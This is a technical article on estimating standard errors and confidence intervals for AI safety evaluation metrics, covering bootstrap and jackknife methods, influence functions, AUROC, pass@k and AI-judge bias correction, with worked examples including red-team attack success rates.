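Their argument is strong against formulas that someone has to derive by hand, but weaker against the infinitesimal jackknife, because automatic or numerical differentiation lets the same code handle any smooth metric. However, the bootstrap doesn't require the analyst to check that a derivative exists, and its intervals can follow a skewed distribution, which Indeed's engineers mention for average cost and response time. An evaluator who already has working bootstrap code would gain little by replacing it.

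### Model runs that neither method avoids

The bootstrap and the infinitesimal jackknife only reweight stored records, so an evaluator who wants to measure the model's own randomness has to run the model on the same prompts repeatedly. Five answers to each of 200 prompts take 1,000 runs, no matter how the evaluator calculates the interval.

Indeed's engineers recommend running every item several times, then resampling whole items with all their answers. For a failure rate, the infinitesimal jackknife uses the same data, with each item's average as its score. Inspect also averages repeated runs into one score per item by default. If the user turns this off, the metric receives every answer as a separate observation. Miller warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is inconsistent, meaning it doesn't converge to the right value even with unlimited data.

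An evaluator can sometimes remove the noise without extra runs. For multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, this cuts the variance by two thirds. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

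Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it picks its most likely answer, is a less reliable remedy. Indeed's engineers point out that differences in hardware and in how the provider groups requests can still change the answer to an identical prompt. Even if the answers stopped varying, the total variance might not fall. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a temperature of zero removes the noise but raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose because doing so also changes the model's behaviour.

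Wu and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by choosing which items to test. Their method uses earlier models' results to predict how a new model will do on each item, and favours items whose results are hard to predict or would most improve the predictions. It then corrects the predicted average using the observed answers, so the confidence interval remains valid in large samples even if the predictions are poor. On two benchmark suites, it matched the interval width of uniform random sampling with up to five times fewer queries.

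That saves model runs, and the saving is far larger than any the infinitesimal jackknife offers for stored scores. However, the interval is for accuracy on a fixed set of items, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

### When the item set changes the scores

An evaluator can reuse an item's stored score in a resample only if the score doesn't depend on which other items are in the sample. Scores from a classifier that judges each conversation separately meet this condition, but scores don't meet it when the evaluator uses the items to build part of the system under test or part of the attack on it.

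A common example is few-shot prompting, where the evaluator puts a few solved items into the prompt to show the model what to do. In lm-evaluation-harness, the user can set the number of examples and the random seed for choosing them. If the examples come from a separate fixed collection, resampling the test items doesn't change the prompt, so the stored scores remain usable. But when the examples come from the test items, a new sample brings new examples, and the evaluator has to run the model again because it may answer every item differently.

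Optimised prompts and attacks create a stronger dependence. A red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, might search for one piece of text that makes the model comply with as many of 500 harmful requests as possible. A different 500 requests would probably have led to a different text. The success rate on the original 500 is also likely to be too high, because the search fitted the text to those requests. A standard error doesn't correct for that.

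A resample also requires running the model again when the uncertainty is about the training data. Suppose a developer trains a safety classifier on 500 labelled conversations and wants to know how much its failure rate would vary if it were trained on a different 500. The developer then has to retrain the classifier on each bootstrap resample and run it on the test set.

An evaluation step can depend on the whole item set without requiring a rerun for each resample. For example, if a classifier gives each conversation a risk score and the evaluator chooses the cutoff for flagging after seeing all the scores, the evaluator can choose it again in each bootstrap round from the stored scores. A round would require a rerun only if the scores changed.

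Influence values make it possible to see what a calculation from stored scores leaves out. Let s_j(w) be the expected score on item j when the evaluator builds the pipeline with item weights w. The failure rate is Σ w_j s_j(w), and its influence values are

U_i = (s_i − s̄) + (1/n) Σ_j D_ij

where D_ij is the rate at which the expected score on item j changes as weight moves towards item i. Stored scores supply s_i − s̄ but not the D_ij. The missing part can be large even when each individual change is tiny. Suppose one more copy of an item among 500 raised every item's chance of failure by 0.0006. The average D_ij would then be about 0.3, while the typical size of s_i − s̄ at a failure rate of 16% is 0.37. A bootstrap of the stored scores leaves out the same part.

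An evaluator can often avoid reruns by making a narrower claim. The red team could optimise its attack on 250 requests and test it on the other 250. Stored scores then give a valid interval for this particular attack's success rate, without the optimism that comes from testing on the same requests. The standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with 500 test requests. This still seems the better choice for many safety decisions, which usually depend on whether a specific system, prompt or attack works on new cases. The methods that need more computation are for claims about the whole procedure, such as how well the red team's search would do if it started again with other requests.

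### Perturbing one item at a time

For a claim about the whole procedure, the infinitesimal jackknife still needs the derivative U_i. Computing it by differentiating through the pipeline requires access to the model's internals and scores that change smoothly with the item weights. APIs normally don't provide gradients. Even full access may not yield a useful derivative, because a prompt either contains an example or doesn't, and a search over attack texts jumps from one text to another.

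The evaluator could instead leave out or slightly down-weight each item in turn and rerun the pipeline each time. With 500 items, this takes about 500 extra runs. A bootstrap with reruns needs fewer. *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap* (2013) describes 200 rounds as usually plenty for a standard error, and Stan's *Error statistics from the bootstrap*, a guide for users of a statistical modelling program, suggests about a hundred. The method meant to save model runs would therefore need about 2.5 to 5 times as many as the bootstrap.

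Rerunning the model also adds noise if its answers are random. Leaving out one item in 500 changes a failure rate by a fraction of a percentage point, but fresh answers to the other 499 can change it by more. If the failure rate has variance τ² across repeated runs on the same items, the ordinary jackknife estimate of sampling variance is too high by about nτ². With 500 items and a run-to-run standard deviation of one percentage point, the excess is 500 × 0.01² = 0.05, equivalent to a standard error of 22 points. The correct standard error for a 16% failure rate on 500 items is 1.6 points. Smaller changes in weight make this worse because the effect shrinks while the noise stays the same. Fixing the random seed helps only if similar prompts then lead to similar answers.

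A bootstrap with reruns doesn't have this problem. Its rounds vary about as much as whole evaluations on fresh items would, so the variance includes the noise only once.

### Covariances across bootstrap runs

In 2014 Efron published a way of estimating influence values from bootstrap runs without perturbing the items one by one. In each round, let N_i be the number of times item i came up and let t be the metric. Then

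U_i = n Cov(N_i, t)

Var = (1/n²) Σ U_i² = Σ Cov(N_i, t)²

where the covariance is over bootstrap rounds. If the metric tends to be high in rounds with extra copies of item i, then U_i is positive. Peng and colleagues show that a linear regression of the metric on the bootstrap weights gives the same variance when it includes all possible rounds. The regression view also suggests why the method needs many runs. With 500 items, there are about 500 slopes to estimate.

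Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, worked out the error from using a limited number of rounds, B. Each estimated covariance is a little too high or too low. Squaring makes both kinds of error positive, and the errors then add up over all the items. On average, the variance comes out too high by about

n v / B

where v is the variance of t across the rounds. With n = 500 and B = 200, the excess is 2.5v. Wager and colleagues correct for this by subtracting n v / B from the estimate. The correction reduces the number of rounds needed from the order of n^1.5, which is about 11,000 for 500 items, to the order of n.

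The table applies their formulas to a smooth metric with 500 items. It also gives the Monte Carlo error of a plain bootstrap standard error from the same B runs.

| Bootstrap runs B | Excess in uncorrected standard error | Typical error after correction | Typical error of plain bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 11% | 5% |
| 500 | 41% | 5% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1% | 1% |

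The plain bootstrap is at least as precise in every row. An evaluator who has already done the runs can take the standard deviation of their results and does not need the covariances.

Efron's formula was designed for a different quantity, the average of the metric over all the bootstrap rounds. Statisticians call this averaging "bagging", and random forests use it to combine many decision trees. Bootstrapping such an average directly would take a set of runs within every resample, for example 200 × 200 = 40,000 runs, while Efron's formula needs only one set of a few hundred. In an example with 164 patients, Wager and colleagues got a reasonable estimate from 500 rounds. A safety monitor that averages classifiers trained on bootstrap samples could use the formula with almost no extra computation, because the classifiers are already trained.

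The formula can give too small a standard error for a metric from a single run, because averaging smooths out jumps in the pipeline and randomness in the answers, both of which affect a single run. *Bootstrap aggregation for model selection in the model-free formalism*, which applies the formula to molecular physics data, repeats Efron's observation that the smoothed standard error is never larger than the plain bootstrap one. An upper bound on a failure rate could therefore be too low if it used the smoothed standard error.

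The formula can also underestimate the variance of the average itself. According to Wager and colleagues, it includes the separate effects of the items but leaves out the effects of their combinations, which the ordinary jackknife counts more than once. For a prediction from prostate cancer data, the formula gave a variance of 0.067 and the ordinary jackknife gave 0.093. Wager and colleagues suggest that the mean of the two, 0.08, is probably less biased than either.

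Peng and colleagues conclude, for a more basic reason, that the formula may be appropriate only in limited cases. The average depends on the data through samples of n items at a time, and the distribution of such samples need not get close to its population counterpart as n grows.

There is some evidence that intervals based on the formula work in the setting Efron had in mind. *Confidence intervals centered on bootstrap smoothed estimators* (Kabaila and Wijethunga, 2016) studied the case where an analyst uses a preliminary test to choose between two regression models. Efron's interval had better coverage than the usual one calculated after the choice. A regression with two candidate models is much simpler than an attack search, so this is weak support for using the formula in safety evaluations.

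### Retraining and influence functions

When the uncertain data are training examples, calculus can in principle replace retraining. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, H the Hessian of the average loss, and m(θ) the safety metric on a fixed test set. Then

U_i = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Increasing the weight on example i pushes the parameters in the direction −g_i, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on that example. Multiplying −g_i by the inverse Hessian gives the change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is flat. Taking the dot product of this change with the gradient of the metric m gives U_i, the resulting change in the metric. The sum of the squared U_i, divided by n², estimates the metric's variance without any retraining. The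 metric has to change smoothly with the parameters, so the evaluator would use the average probability of failure instead of a count of failures.

Machine-learning researchers call this calculation an influence function and mostly use it to find the training examples behind a model's output. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes why it is hard to apply to neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also far too large to invert exactly. For a network with 100 million parameters, it has 10^16 entries. Practical methods simplify it. GradSim leaves out the curvature, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer.

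The usual repairs also change what the calculation estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, notes that influence functions for neural networks approximate a "proximal Bregman response function" instead of the result of retraining. Roughly, this function describes how the trained model would respond to a change in the data if it had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs, a restriction that doesn't apply when retraining from scratch.

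Tests of influence estimates against actual retraining have had mixed results. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget training data, summarises experiments by Basu and colleagues in which the estimates for deep networks often failed to predict the effects of retraining. Accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation, among other things. *IMU* adds that later work has defended using influence functions in deep networks.

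Part of the failure may come from noise in the retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network trained on data about concrete. Leaving out one example changed the output much less than changing the random seed did, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. When the experimenters averaged over many seeds, the predicted effects matched the actual ones. They made the predictions by differentiating through the training steps, which takes more compute than using the inverse Hessian. A standard error for a single trained model would have to include the variation between seeds, and measuring that takes several training runs.

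In November 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test of influence functions on GPT-2-style language models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with all the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and one without them. After confirming that the property was learned from those sentences, they checked whether influence functions ranked them highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but not all of them had the property, and the share that did varied with the property, the model size and the method. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues, in which removing highly influential sentences reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones.

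These results support using influence functions to find relevant training data. A standard error requires the U_i to have the right sizes as well as the right ranking, because their squares enter the variance. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale all gradients to the same length so that a few large ones don't dominate the ranking. That makes sense for a search, but it removes the size information used in the variance formula, so summing the squares of these scores would give a meaningless number.

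Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions by describing the uncertainty in its parameters with a normal distribution. They tried several covariance matrices, including the one given by the infinitesimal jackknife, H⁻¹JH⁻¹, where H is the Hessian and J is the sum of the squared gradients. Their uncertainty estimates for individual predictions were competitive with those from ensembles of separately trained networks, although H⁻¹ alone worked best. They caution that the theory doesn't fully apply to neural networks, because different parameters can produce the same network. Good uncertainty estimates for predictions also don't establish that an interval for a failure rate has 95% coverage.

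Little evidence supports standard errors from influence functions for a deep network trained from scratch, so a safety claim shouldn't rest on them alone. The method is more likely to work when the developer trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, because with a standard penalised loss this layer has a single minimum and a Hessian small enough to invert. Lu and colleagues also got competitive results when they treated every layer except the last as fixed.

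### Twenty groups instead of 500 items

If a pipeline has to run again, the evaluator can save money by working with groups of items. Suppose the evaluator divides 500 items at random into G = 20 groups of 25. One design leaves out each group in turn and runs the pipeline on the other 475 items. If T_(g) is the metric without group g and T_(·) is the average of the 20 results, the jackknife formula becomes

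Var = ((G − 1)/G) Σ (T_(g) − T_(·))²

Another design runs the whole pipeline separately on each group. With T_g for the result on group g and T̄ for the average of the results,

Var = Σ (T_g − T̄)² / (G(G − 1))

Suppose a red team optimises its attack separately on each of the 20 groups, and the success rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 11/√20, or 2.5 points.

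Both designs estimate a variance from only 20 results, so the estimated standard error is typically off by about 16%. To allow for this, the evaluator takes multipliers from the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, using 2.09 instead of 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.73 instead of 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. The red team's 95% interval then extends about 5 points on each side of the estimate.

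The next table compares the designs for 500 items. It assumes that a full run costs $9,337, the HELM price, and that cost is proportional to the number of items. The last column shows the typical standard error each design would give for a 16% failure rate if fresh answers alone made the rate vary by one point. The correct standard error for a single full run is 1.6 points.

| Design | Pipeline runs | Items processed | Cost | Reported standard error |
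|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap with 200 reruns | 200 | 100,000 | $1.9 million | 1.6 |
| Bootstrap with 20 reruns | 20 | 10,000 | $187,000 | 1.6 |
| Leave out one item at a time | 500 | 249,500 | $4.7 million | 22 |
| Covariances, after correction | 500 | 250,000 | $4.7 million | 1.3 |
| Leave out one of 20 groups | 20 | 9,500 | $177,000 | 4.5 |
| Run 20 groups separately | 20 | 500 | $9,337 | 1.6 |

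Separate groups need by far the least computation because each item goes through the pipeline only once, but each run has only 25 items. An attack optimised on 25 requests may overfit them, so its success rate may vary differently from that of an attack optimised on 500. The evaluator can check by comparing T̄ with the result of the full run. If they are far apart, the pipeline behaves differently on small sets and the standard error probably doesn't apply to the full run.

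Leaving out one group keeps the pipeline close to its full size, but the noise from fresh answers is still counted many times over in the variance estimate. The evaluator could estimate this noise from repeated full runs and subtract it, but in the table's example that would remove about nine tenths of the variance estimate and leave a remainder too uncertain to use. The design suits pipelines that give the same result each time they run on the same items.

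For a noisy pipeline that needs several hundred items to work properly, a bootstrap with about 20 reruns takes nearly the same amount of compute and accounts for the noise correctly. However, a bootstrap draw contains duplicates, and a draw of 500 items has only about 316 different ones. If the pipeline takes its prompt examples or training data from the same draw, the evaluator has to keep all copies of an item on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the answer to a test item may appear in the model's prompt or training data.

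## What are the formulas for common safety metrics?

The formulas for other safety metrics use the same calculation as the F1 example, which finds the influence value U_i for each item and then computes Var = (1/n²) Σ U_i². They all assume the items are independent and use stored scores.

### Ratios

Many safety metrics are rates within a subset whose size the evaluator doesn't fix in advance. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really contain a harmful request. A refusal rate may count only the prompts that a grader considered harmful. Both have the form

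R = Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i b_i

For precision, b_i is 1 if the classifier flagged item i, and a_i is 1 if it flagged the item correctly. For the refusal rate, b_i marks the harmful prompts and a_i the harmful prompts that the model refused. Moving weight towards item i changes the numerator at the rate a_i − ā and the denominator at the rate b_i − b̄, where ā and b̄ are averages over all n items. The quotient rule then gives

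U_i = (a_i − R b_i) / b̄

Var = Σ (a_i − R b_i)² / (n b̄)²

In the example of 200 conversations, the classifier flagged 52 and was right about 40, so its precision is 0.769 and b̄ is 0.26. The influence value is 0.888 for a true positive, −2.959 for a false positive and 0 for the 148 conversations it didn't flag. The standard error of the precision is 0.058.

The ordinary formula for a proportion gives the same standard error if n is the size of the subset: √(0.769 × 0.231 / 52) = 0.058. This works for any share within a subset, so the recall of 40/60 has a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333 / 60) = 0.061. In the linear approximation, the random size of the subset adds nothing to the variance.

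The general formula is needed when b_i is a count. Suppose an AI agent takes 20 actions in each of 100 tasks, and 60 of the 2,000 actions are unsafe. If five of the tasks have 12 unsafe actions each, U_i is 0.57 for those five tasks and −0.03 for the other 95. The rate of unsafe actions is 3%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Treating the actions as 2,000 separate items would give a standard error of 0.4 points.

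*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives conditions for a family of metrics that includes sensitivity (recall), specificity, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between verdicts and labels. The metric must have continuous derivatives, and its denominators must stay away from zero. The conditions also exclude values of exactly 0% or 100%. If the classifier had flagged only five conversations, all correctly, every influence value for precision would be zero and the formula would give a standard error of zero. Failure rates near zero cause the same problem.

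### Averages over harm categories

Safety benchmarks often sort prompts into categories such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and report a weighted average of the failure rates. Let s̄_k be the failure rate in category k, n_k its number of items and v_k its chosen weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

M = Σ v_k s̄_k

U_i = v_k (n / n_k) (s_i − s̄_k) for an item in category k

Var = Σ v_k² s̄_k (1 − s̄_k) / n_k

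The last line applies to yes-or-no scores. It holds whether the evaluator fixed the number of items per category or let it vary, as long as the weights v_k are fixed and every category has enough items to estimate its rate. The small-sample correction becomes n_k/(n_k − 1) within each category.

When categories are weighted equally, a small one can account for most of the uncertainty. For example, 600 prompts might be split into four categories of 20, 200, 200 and 180, with a failure rate of 10% in each. The equally weighted average then has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and the category with 20 prompts contributes 76% of the variance. With 150 prompts in each category, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points.

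The weights can also represent how common each kind of request is in real use. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) write a model's overall failure rate as a sum of this kind in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, weighting each group by its share of prompts. The example classifier's 8.8% failure rate in real use, calculated earlier assuming 1% of conversations are harmful, is also such a sum. Its standard error is 2.3 percentage points, nearly all of which comes from the 140 harmless conversations.

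If the evaluator estimates the weights from N logged conversations, the variance increases by

(Σ v_k s̄_k² − M²) / N

With 1,000 logged conversations, this would add only 0.0000006 to the classifier's variance of 0.00055. The addition matters more when failure rates differ widely between categories and the log is short.

### Differences between two systems

When two systems, A and B, run on the same items, the variance of the difference in their metrics is

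Var = (1/n²) Σ [U_i(B) − U_i(A)]²

Suppose a second classifier, B, is run on the same 200 conversations as classifier A. B catches 48 of the 60 harmful requests and wrongly flags 8 harmless conversations, so its F1 is 0.828, compared with 0.714 for A.

| Outcome | Items | U_i for B | U_i for A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch a harmful request | 38 | 0.594 | 1.020 | −0.426 |
| Only B catches it | 10 | 0.594 | −1.276 | 1.870 |
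| Only A catches it | 2 | −1.427 | 1.020 | −2.447 |
| Neither catches it | 10 | −1.427 | −1.276 | −0.151 |
| Both wrongly flag a harmless conversation | 5 | −1.427 | −1.276 | −0.151 |
| Only A wrongly flags it | 7 | 0 | −1.276 | 1.276 |
| Only B wrongly flags it | 3 | −1.427 | 0 | −1.427 |
| Neither flags it | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 71.7, so the standard error is √71.7 / 200 = 0.042. The 95% interval for the improvement in F1 is 0.030 to 0.196. Ignoring the pairing and adding the two variances would give a standard error of 0.062 and an interval of −0.007 to 0.234, which includes zero. The 22 conversations that only one classifier gets right account for 90% of the paired variance.

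Hong and colleagues prove that the paired difference is approximately normal in large samples, under the same conditions as for a single metric plus stable covariances between the two systems. The two systems must also disagree on a reasonable number of items. With only two or three disagreements, the normal approximation would be poor no matter how many items they agreed on.

### Success within k attempts

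An attacker can usually try the same harmful request more than once, so some evaluations report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Coding benchmarks call the corresponding metric pass@k. If c of m runs on an item succeeded, with m at least k, the unbiased estimate for that item is

s_i = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. For any particular choice of k independent runs, the chance of at least one success is exactly the quantity the evaluator wants. Averaging over all the choices leaves that expected value unchanged and makes use of every run.

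With two successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. This simpler estimate is too low on average because the function is concave in p, so it would understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

The overall metric is the mean of the s_i, so U_i is s_i − s̄ and the variance formula for a failure rate applies. The spread of the s_i already includes the variation between runs, so the formula needs no separate term for it.

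Suppose an evaluator runs an attack ten times on each of 100 requests. The attack never succeeds on 80 of them, succeeds once on ten, twice on five and eight times on the last five. The success rate for a single attempt is 6%. The estimated probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 0, 0.5, 0.778 and 1 for the four groups, which gives a mean of 13.9% over all 100 requests, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Pooling all 1,000 runs would give 1 − 0.94⁵ = 26.6%, almost twice as much, because it doesn't account for the successes being concentrated in a few requests.

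The same formula covers the chance that a system behaves safely in all k attempts, which is 1 minus the chance of at least one failure. It requires the runs on an item to be independent and come from the same procedure. If an attacker rewrites the prompt after reading each refusal, the evaluator has to run whole sequences of k attempts and score each one as a success or a failure.

### AUROC

A safety monitor may give each case a risk score and leave the cutoff for later. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A tie counts as half. Let i run over the n₁ harmful cases and j over the n₀ harmless ones, and let ψ_ij be 1 if case i scores higher than case j, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. With item weights,

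A = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ψ_ij / (P Q)

where P is the total weight on harmful cases and Q the total weight on harmless ones.

Define V_i as the share of harmless cases that harmful case i outscores, and V_j as the share of harmful cases that outscore harmless case j. Adding weight to harmful case i raises the double sum at the rate Q V_i, and it also raises P. The derivative of A is therefore (V_i − A)/P, and P is n₁/n at equal weights. The same steps work for a harmless case. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves A unchanged, so these derivatives are already the influence values:

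U_i = (n / n₁)(V_i − A) for a harmful case

U_j = (n / n₀)(V_j − A) for a harmless case

Var = Σ_i (V_i − A)² / n₁² + Σ_j (V_j − A)² / n₀²

Seven cases are enough to show the calculation.

| Case | Score | Share of comparisons in the right order | Influence value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 1 | 0.389 |
| Harmful | 0.7 | 3/4 | −0.194 |
| Harmful | 0.4 | 3/4 | −0.194 |
| Harmless | 0.8 | 1/3 | −0.875 |
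| Harmless | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 1 | 0.292 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 1 | 0.292 |

Ten of the 12 comparisons are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.833. The harmful cases contribute 0.0417/9 = 0.0046 to the variance and the harmless ones 0.3333/16 = 0.0208, so the standard error is 0.160. Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless case that scored 0.8.

The infinitesimal jackknife can be applied to AUROC because it changes the weights and leaves the scores alone. Every ψ_ij stays fixed, and A is a ratio of polynomials in the weights, which is smooth as long as both groups have some weight. Changing the scores would be a problem for a method based on derivatives, because each ψ_ij stays constant until one score passes another and then jumps. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate isn't smooth in the weights, because its cutoff can jump when they change.

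Retraining also removes the smoothness, because changing the training weights can change the scores. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) deals with this by averaging each comparison over bootstrap training sets that contain neither of the two cases being compared.

Medical statisticians know the two-part variance as DeLong's method, after a 1988 paper. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes the associated test as an influence-function approach. The method differs from the infinitesimal jackknife only in its divisors. The version in *StAR*, a tool for comparing ROC curves, divides the sums by n₁(n₁ − 1) and n₀(n₀ − 1) instead of n₁² and n₀². This raises the standard error in the example from 0.160 to 0.186, but with 100 cases in each group the increase would be half a percent. *StAR* also gives the covariance between two monitors' AUROCs on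 the same cases. Using this covariance to compare the monitors is equivalent to subtracting their influence values item by item.

Both versions leave out part of the variance. The full formula in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* has one term for harmful cases, one for harmless cases and one for the joint effect of a pair. DeLong's method omits the joint term, which shrinks faster than the others as the groups grow. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) describes a variant by Perme and Manevski that includes it. This variant gives 0.188 for the seven cases. An ideal bootstrap that resamples harmful and harmless cases separately would give 0.170. It includes the joint term but lacks the small-sample divisors. An evaluator with few cases is therefore better off with DeLong's version than with the uncorrected formula or this bootstrap.

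The interval A ± 1.96 SE can extend above 1, and with seven cases it does. Schalk et al. (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, calculate the interval for the logit, log(A/(1 − A)), and convert its ends back:

logit(A) ± 1.96 SE / (A(1 − A))

For the seven cases and DeLong's standard error, this gives an interval from 0.27 to 0.99.

The transformation also improves coverage. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated 10,000 data sets per setting. With 40 cases, half of them positive, and a true AUROC of 0.9, the plain interval covered the true value 89% of the time, while the logit interval covered it slightly more often than the intended 95%. Neither interval can be calculated when the observed AUROC is 1.

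Kottas and colleagues also tested a shortcut that needs only the AUROC and the total number of cases. Its median coverage fell to 76% when one group was nine times as large as the other, which can easily happen when harmful cases are scarce. The logit interval's coverage fell only slightly below 95%.

*Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) quotes a simple approximation to the variance of the AUROC, A(1 − A)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)/4, which can be used to plan an evaluation. It reports that simple formulas of this kind agree well with the bootstrap. At an AUROC of 0.9, the approximation gives a standard error of about 0.009 with 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, and about 0.016 with 100 harmful and 900 harmless cases.

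Complex sampling makes formulas harder to derive. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) considers surveys that select people in several stages with unequal probabilities. It calls an analytical variance "not straightforward" and uses jackknife and bootstrap methods that follow the survey design. The difficulty comes mainly from the sampling stages. If the items only had fixed weights, an evaluator could still use the influence values by replacing the shares V_i and V_j with weighted shares.

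### Failure rates from an AI judge

Many evaluations use an AI model as a judge to decide whether each response is a failure. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of responses it flags, q, is usually a biased estimate of the true failure rate θ. The judge's sensitivity, se, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, sp, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Flagged responses are either real failures or false alarms:

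q = θ se + (1 − θ)(1 − sp)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

θ = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

The evaluator estimates se and sp from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the judge flags 10% of 1,000 responses. In the calibration set, it flags 90 of 100 real failures and passes 190 of 200 acceptable responses. The corrected failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85 = 5.9%.

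This estimate depends on three independent samples, so the evaluator applies the infinitesimal jackknife to each and adds the variances. Let J = se + sp − 1. Let z_i be 1 if the judge flags response i, and t_i be 1 if its verdict on a calibration response is right. The influence values are

(z_i − q) / J for a response with only the judge's verdict

(1 − θ)(t_i − sp) / J for an acceptable calibration response

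−θ (t_i − se) / J for a failed calibration response

With n judged responses, m₀ acceptable calibration responses and m₁ failed ones, the variance is

Var = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / J²

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same variance with the delta method. In the example it has these parts:

| Source of uncertainty | Responses | Variance | Share |
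|---|---|---|---|
| Judged responses | 1,000 | 0.000125 | 30% |
| Specificity | 200 | 0.000291 | 69% |
| Sensitivity | 100 | 0.000004 | 1% |
| Total | | 0.000420 | |

The standard error is 2.0 points, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 9.3%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exact would lower the reported standard error to 1.1 points and the upper bound to 7.7%.

Specificity matters most because most responses are acceptable, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many verdicts. Labelling another 200 acceptable responses would reduce the standard error to 1.66 points, while even an unlimited number of judged responses would reduce it only to 1.72. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget. Here it would put about 259 of the 300 labels on acceptable responses and reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

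For small samples, they add a few artificial successes and failures to each count before calculating the interval. This changes the example's 95% interval from 1.9%–9.9% to 1.3%–9.7%. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every true rate they tried. An interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

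J must be well above zero, because the standard error grows like 1/J. The formula can also give impossible values. If the judge had flagged only 4% of responses, below its false-alarm rate, the estimate would be −1.2%. Lee and colleagues cut off their interval at 0 and 1.

### Sharing one calibration set between models

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set as on the responses under evaluation. Reusing one calibration set for several models saves labels but makes this assumption much stronger. Suppose a second model has the same true failure rate of 5.9%, but the judge passes 97% of its acceptable responses instead of 95% because of its style. The judge then flags 8.1% of its responses, and correcting this with the old calibration gives an estimated failure rate of 3.7%, which makes the second model appear 2.2 points safer than it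 is.

The interval barely reflects this problem. Both corrected rates use the same se and sp, so the influence values of the calibration responses nearly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and calibration error adds less than 0.1 point to the standard error of the difference. With 10,000 judged responses per model, the false difference of 2.2 points would be more than four standard errors from zero.

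*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this kind in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In the biology comparisons, a shared calibration set could produce a confidently negative estimated difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set safely.

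Fiedler calculates all these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples calibration and test items separately. Neither the bootstrap nor the infinitesimal jackknife can detect a calibration set that doesn't fit the model.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error without estimating se and sp. The evaluator needs people to label a random part of the same data. If y_j is the human label and ŷ_j the judge's verdict on labelled response j, the estimate is

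θ = λ q + (1/m) Σ (y_j − λ ŷ_j)

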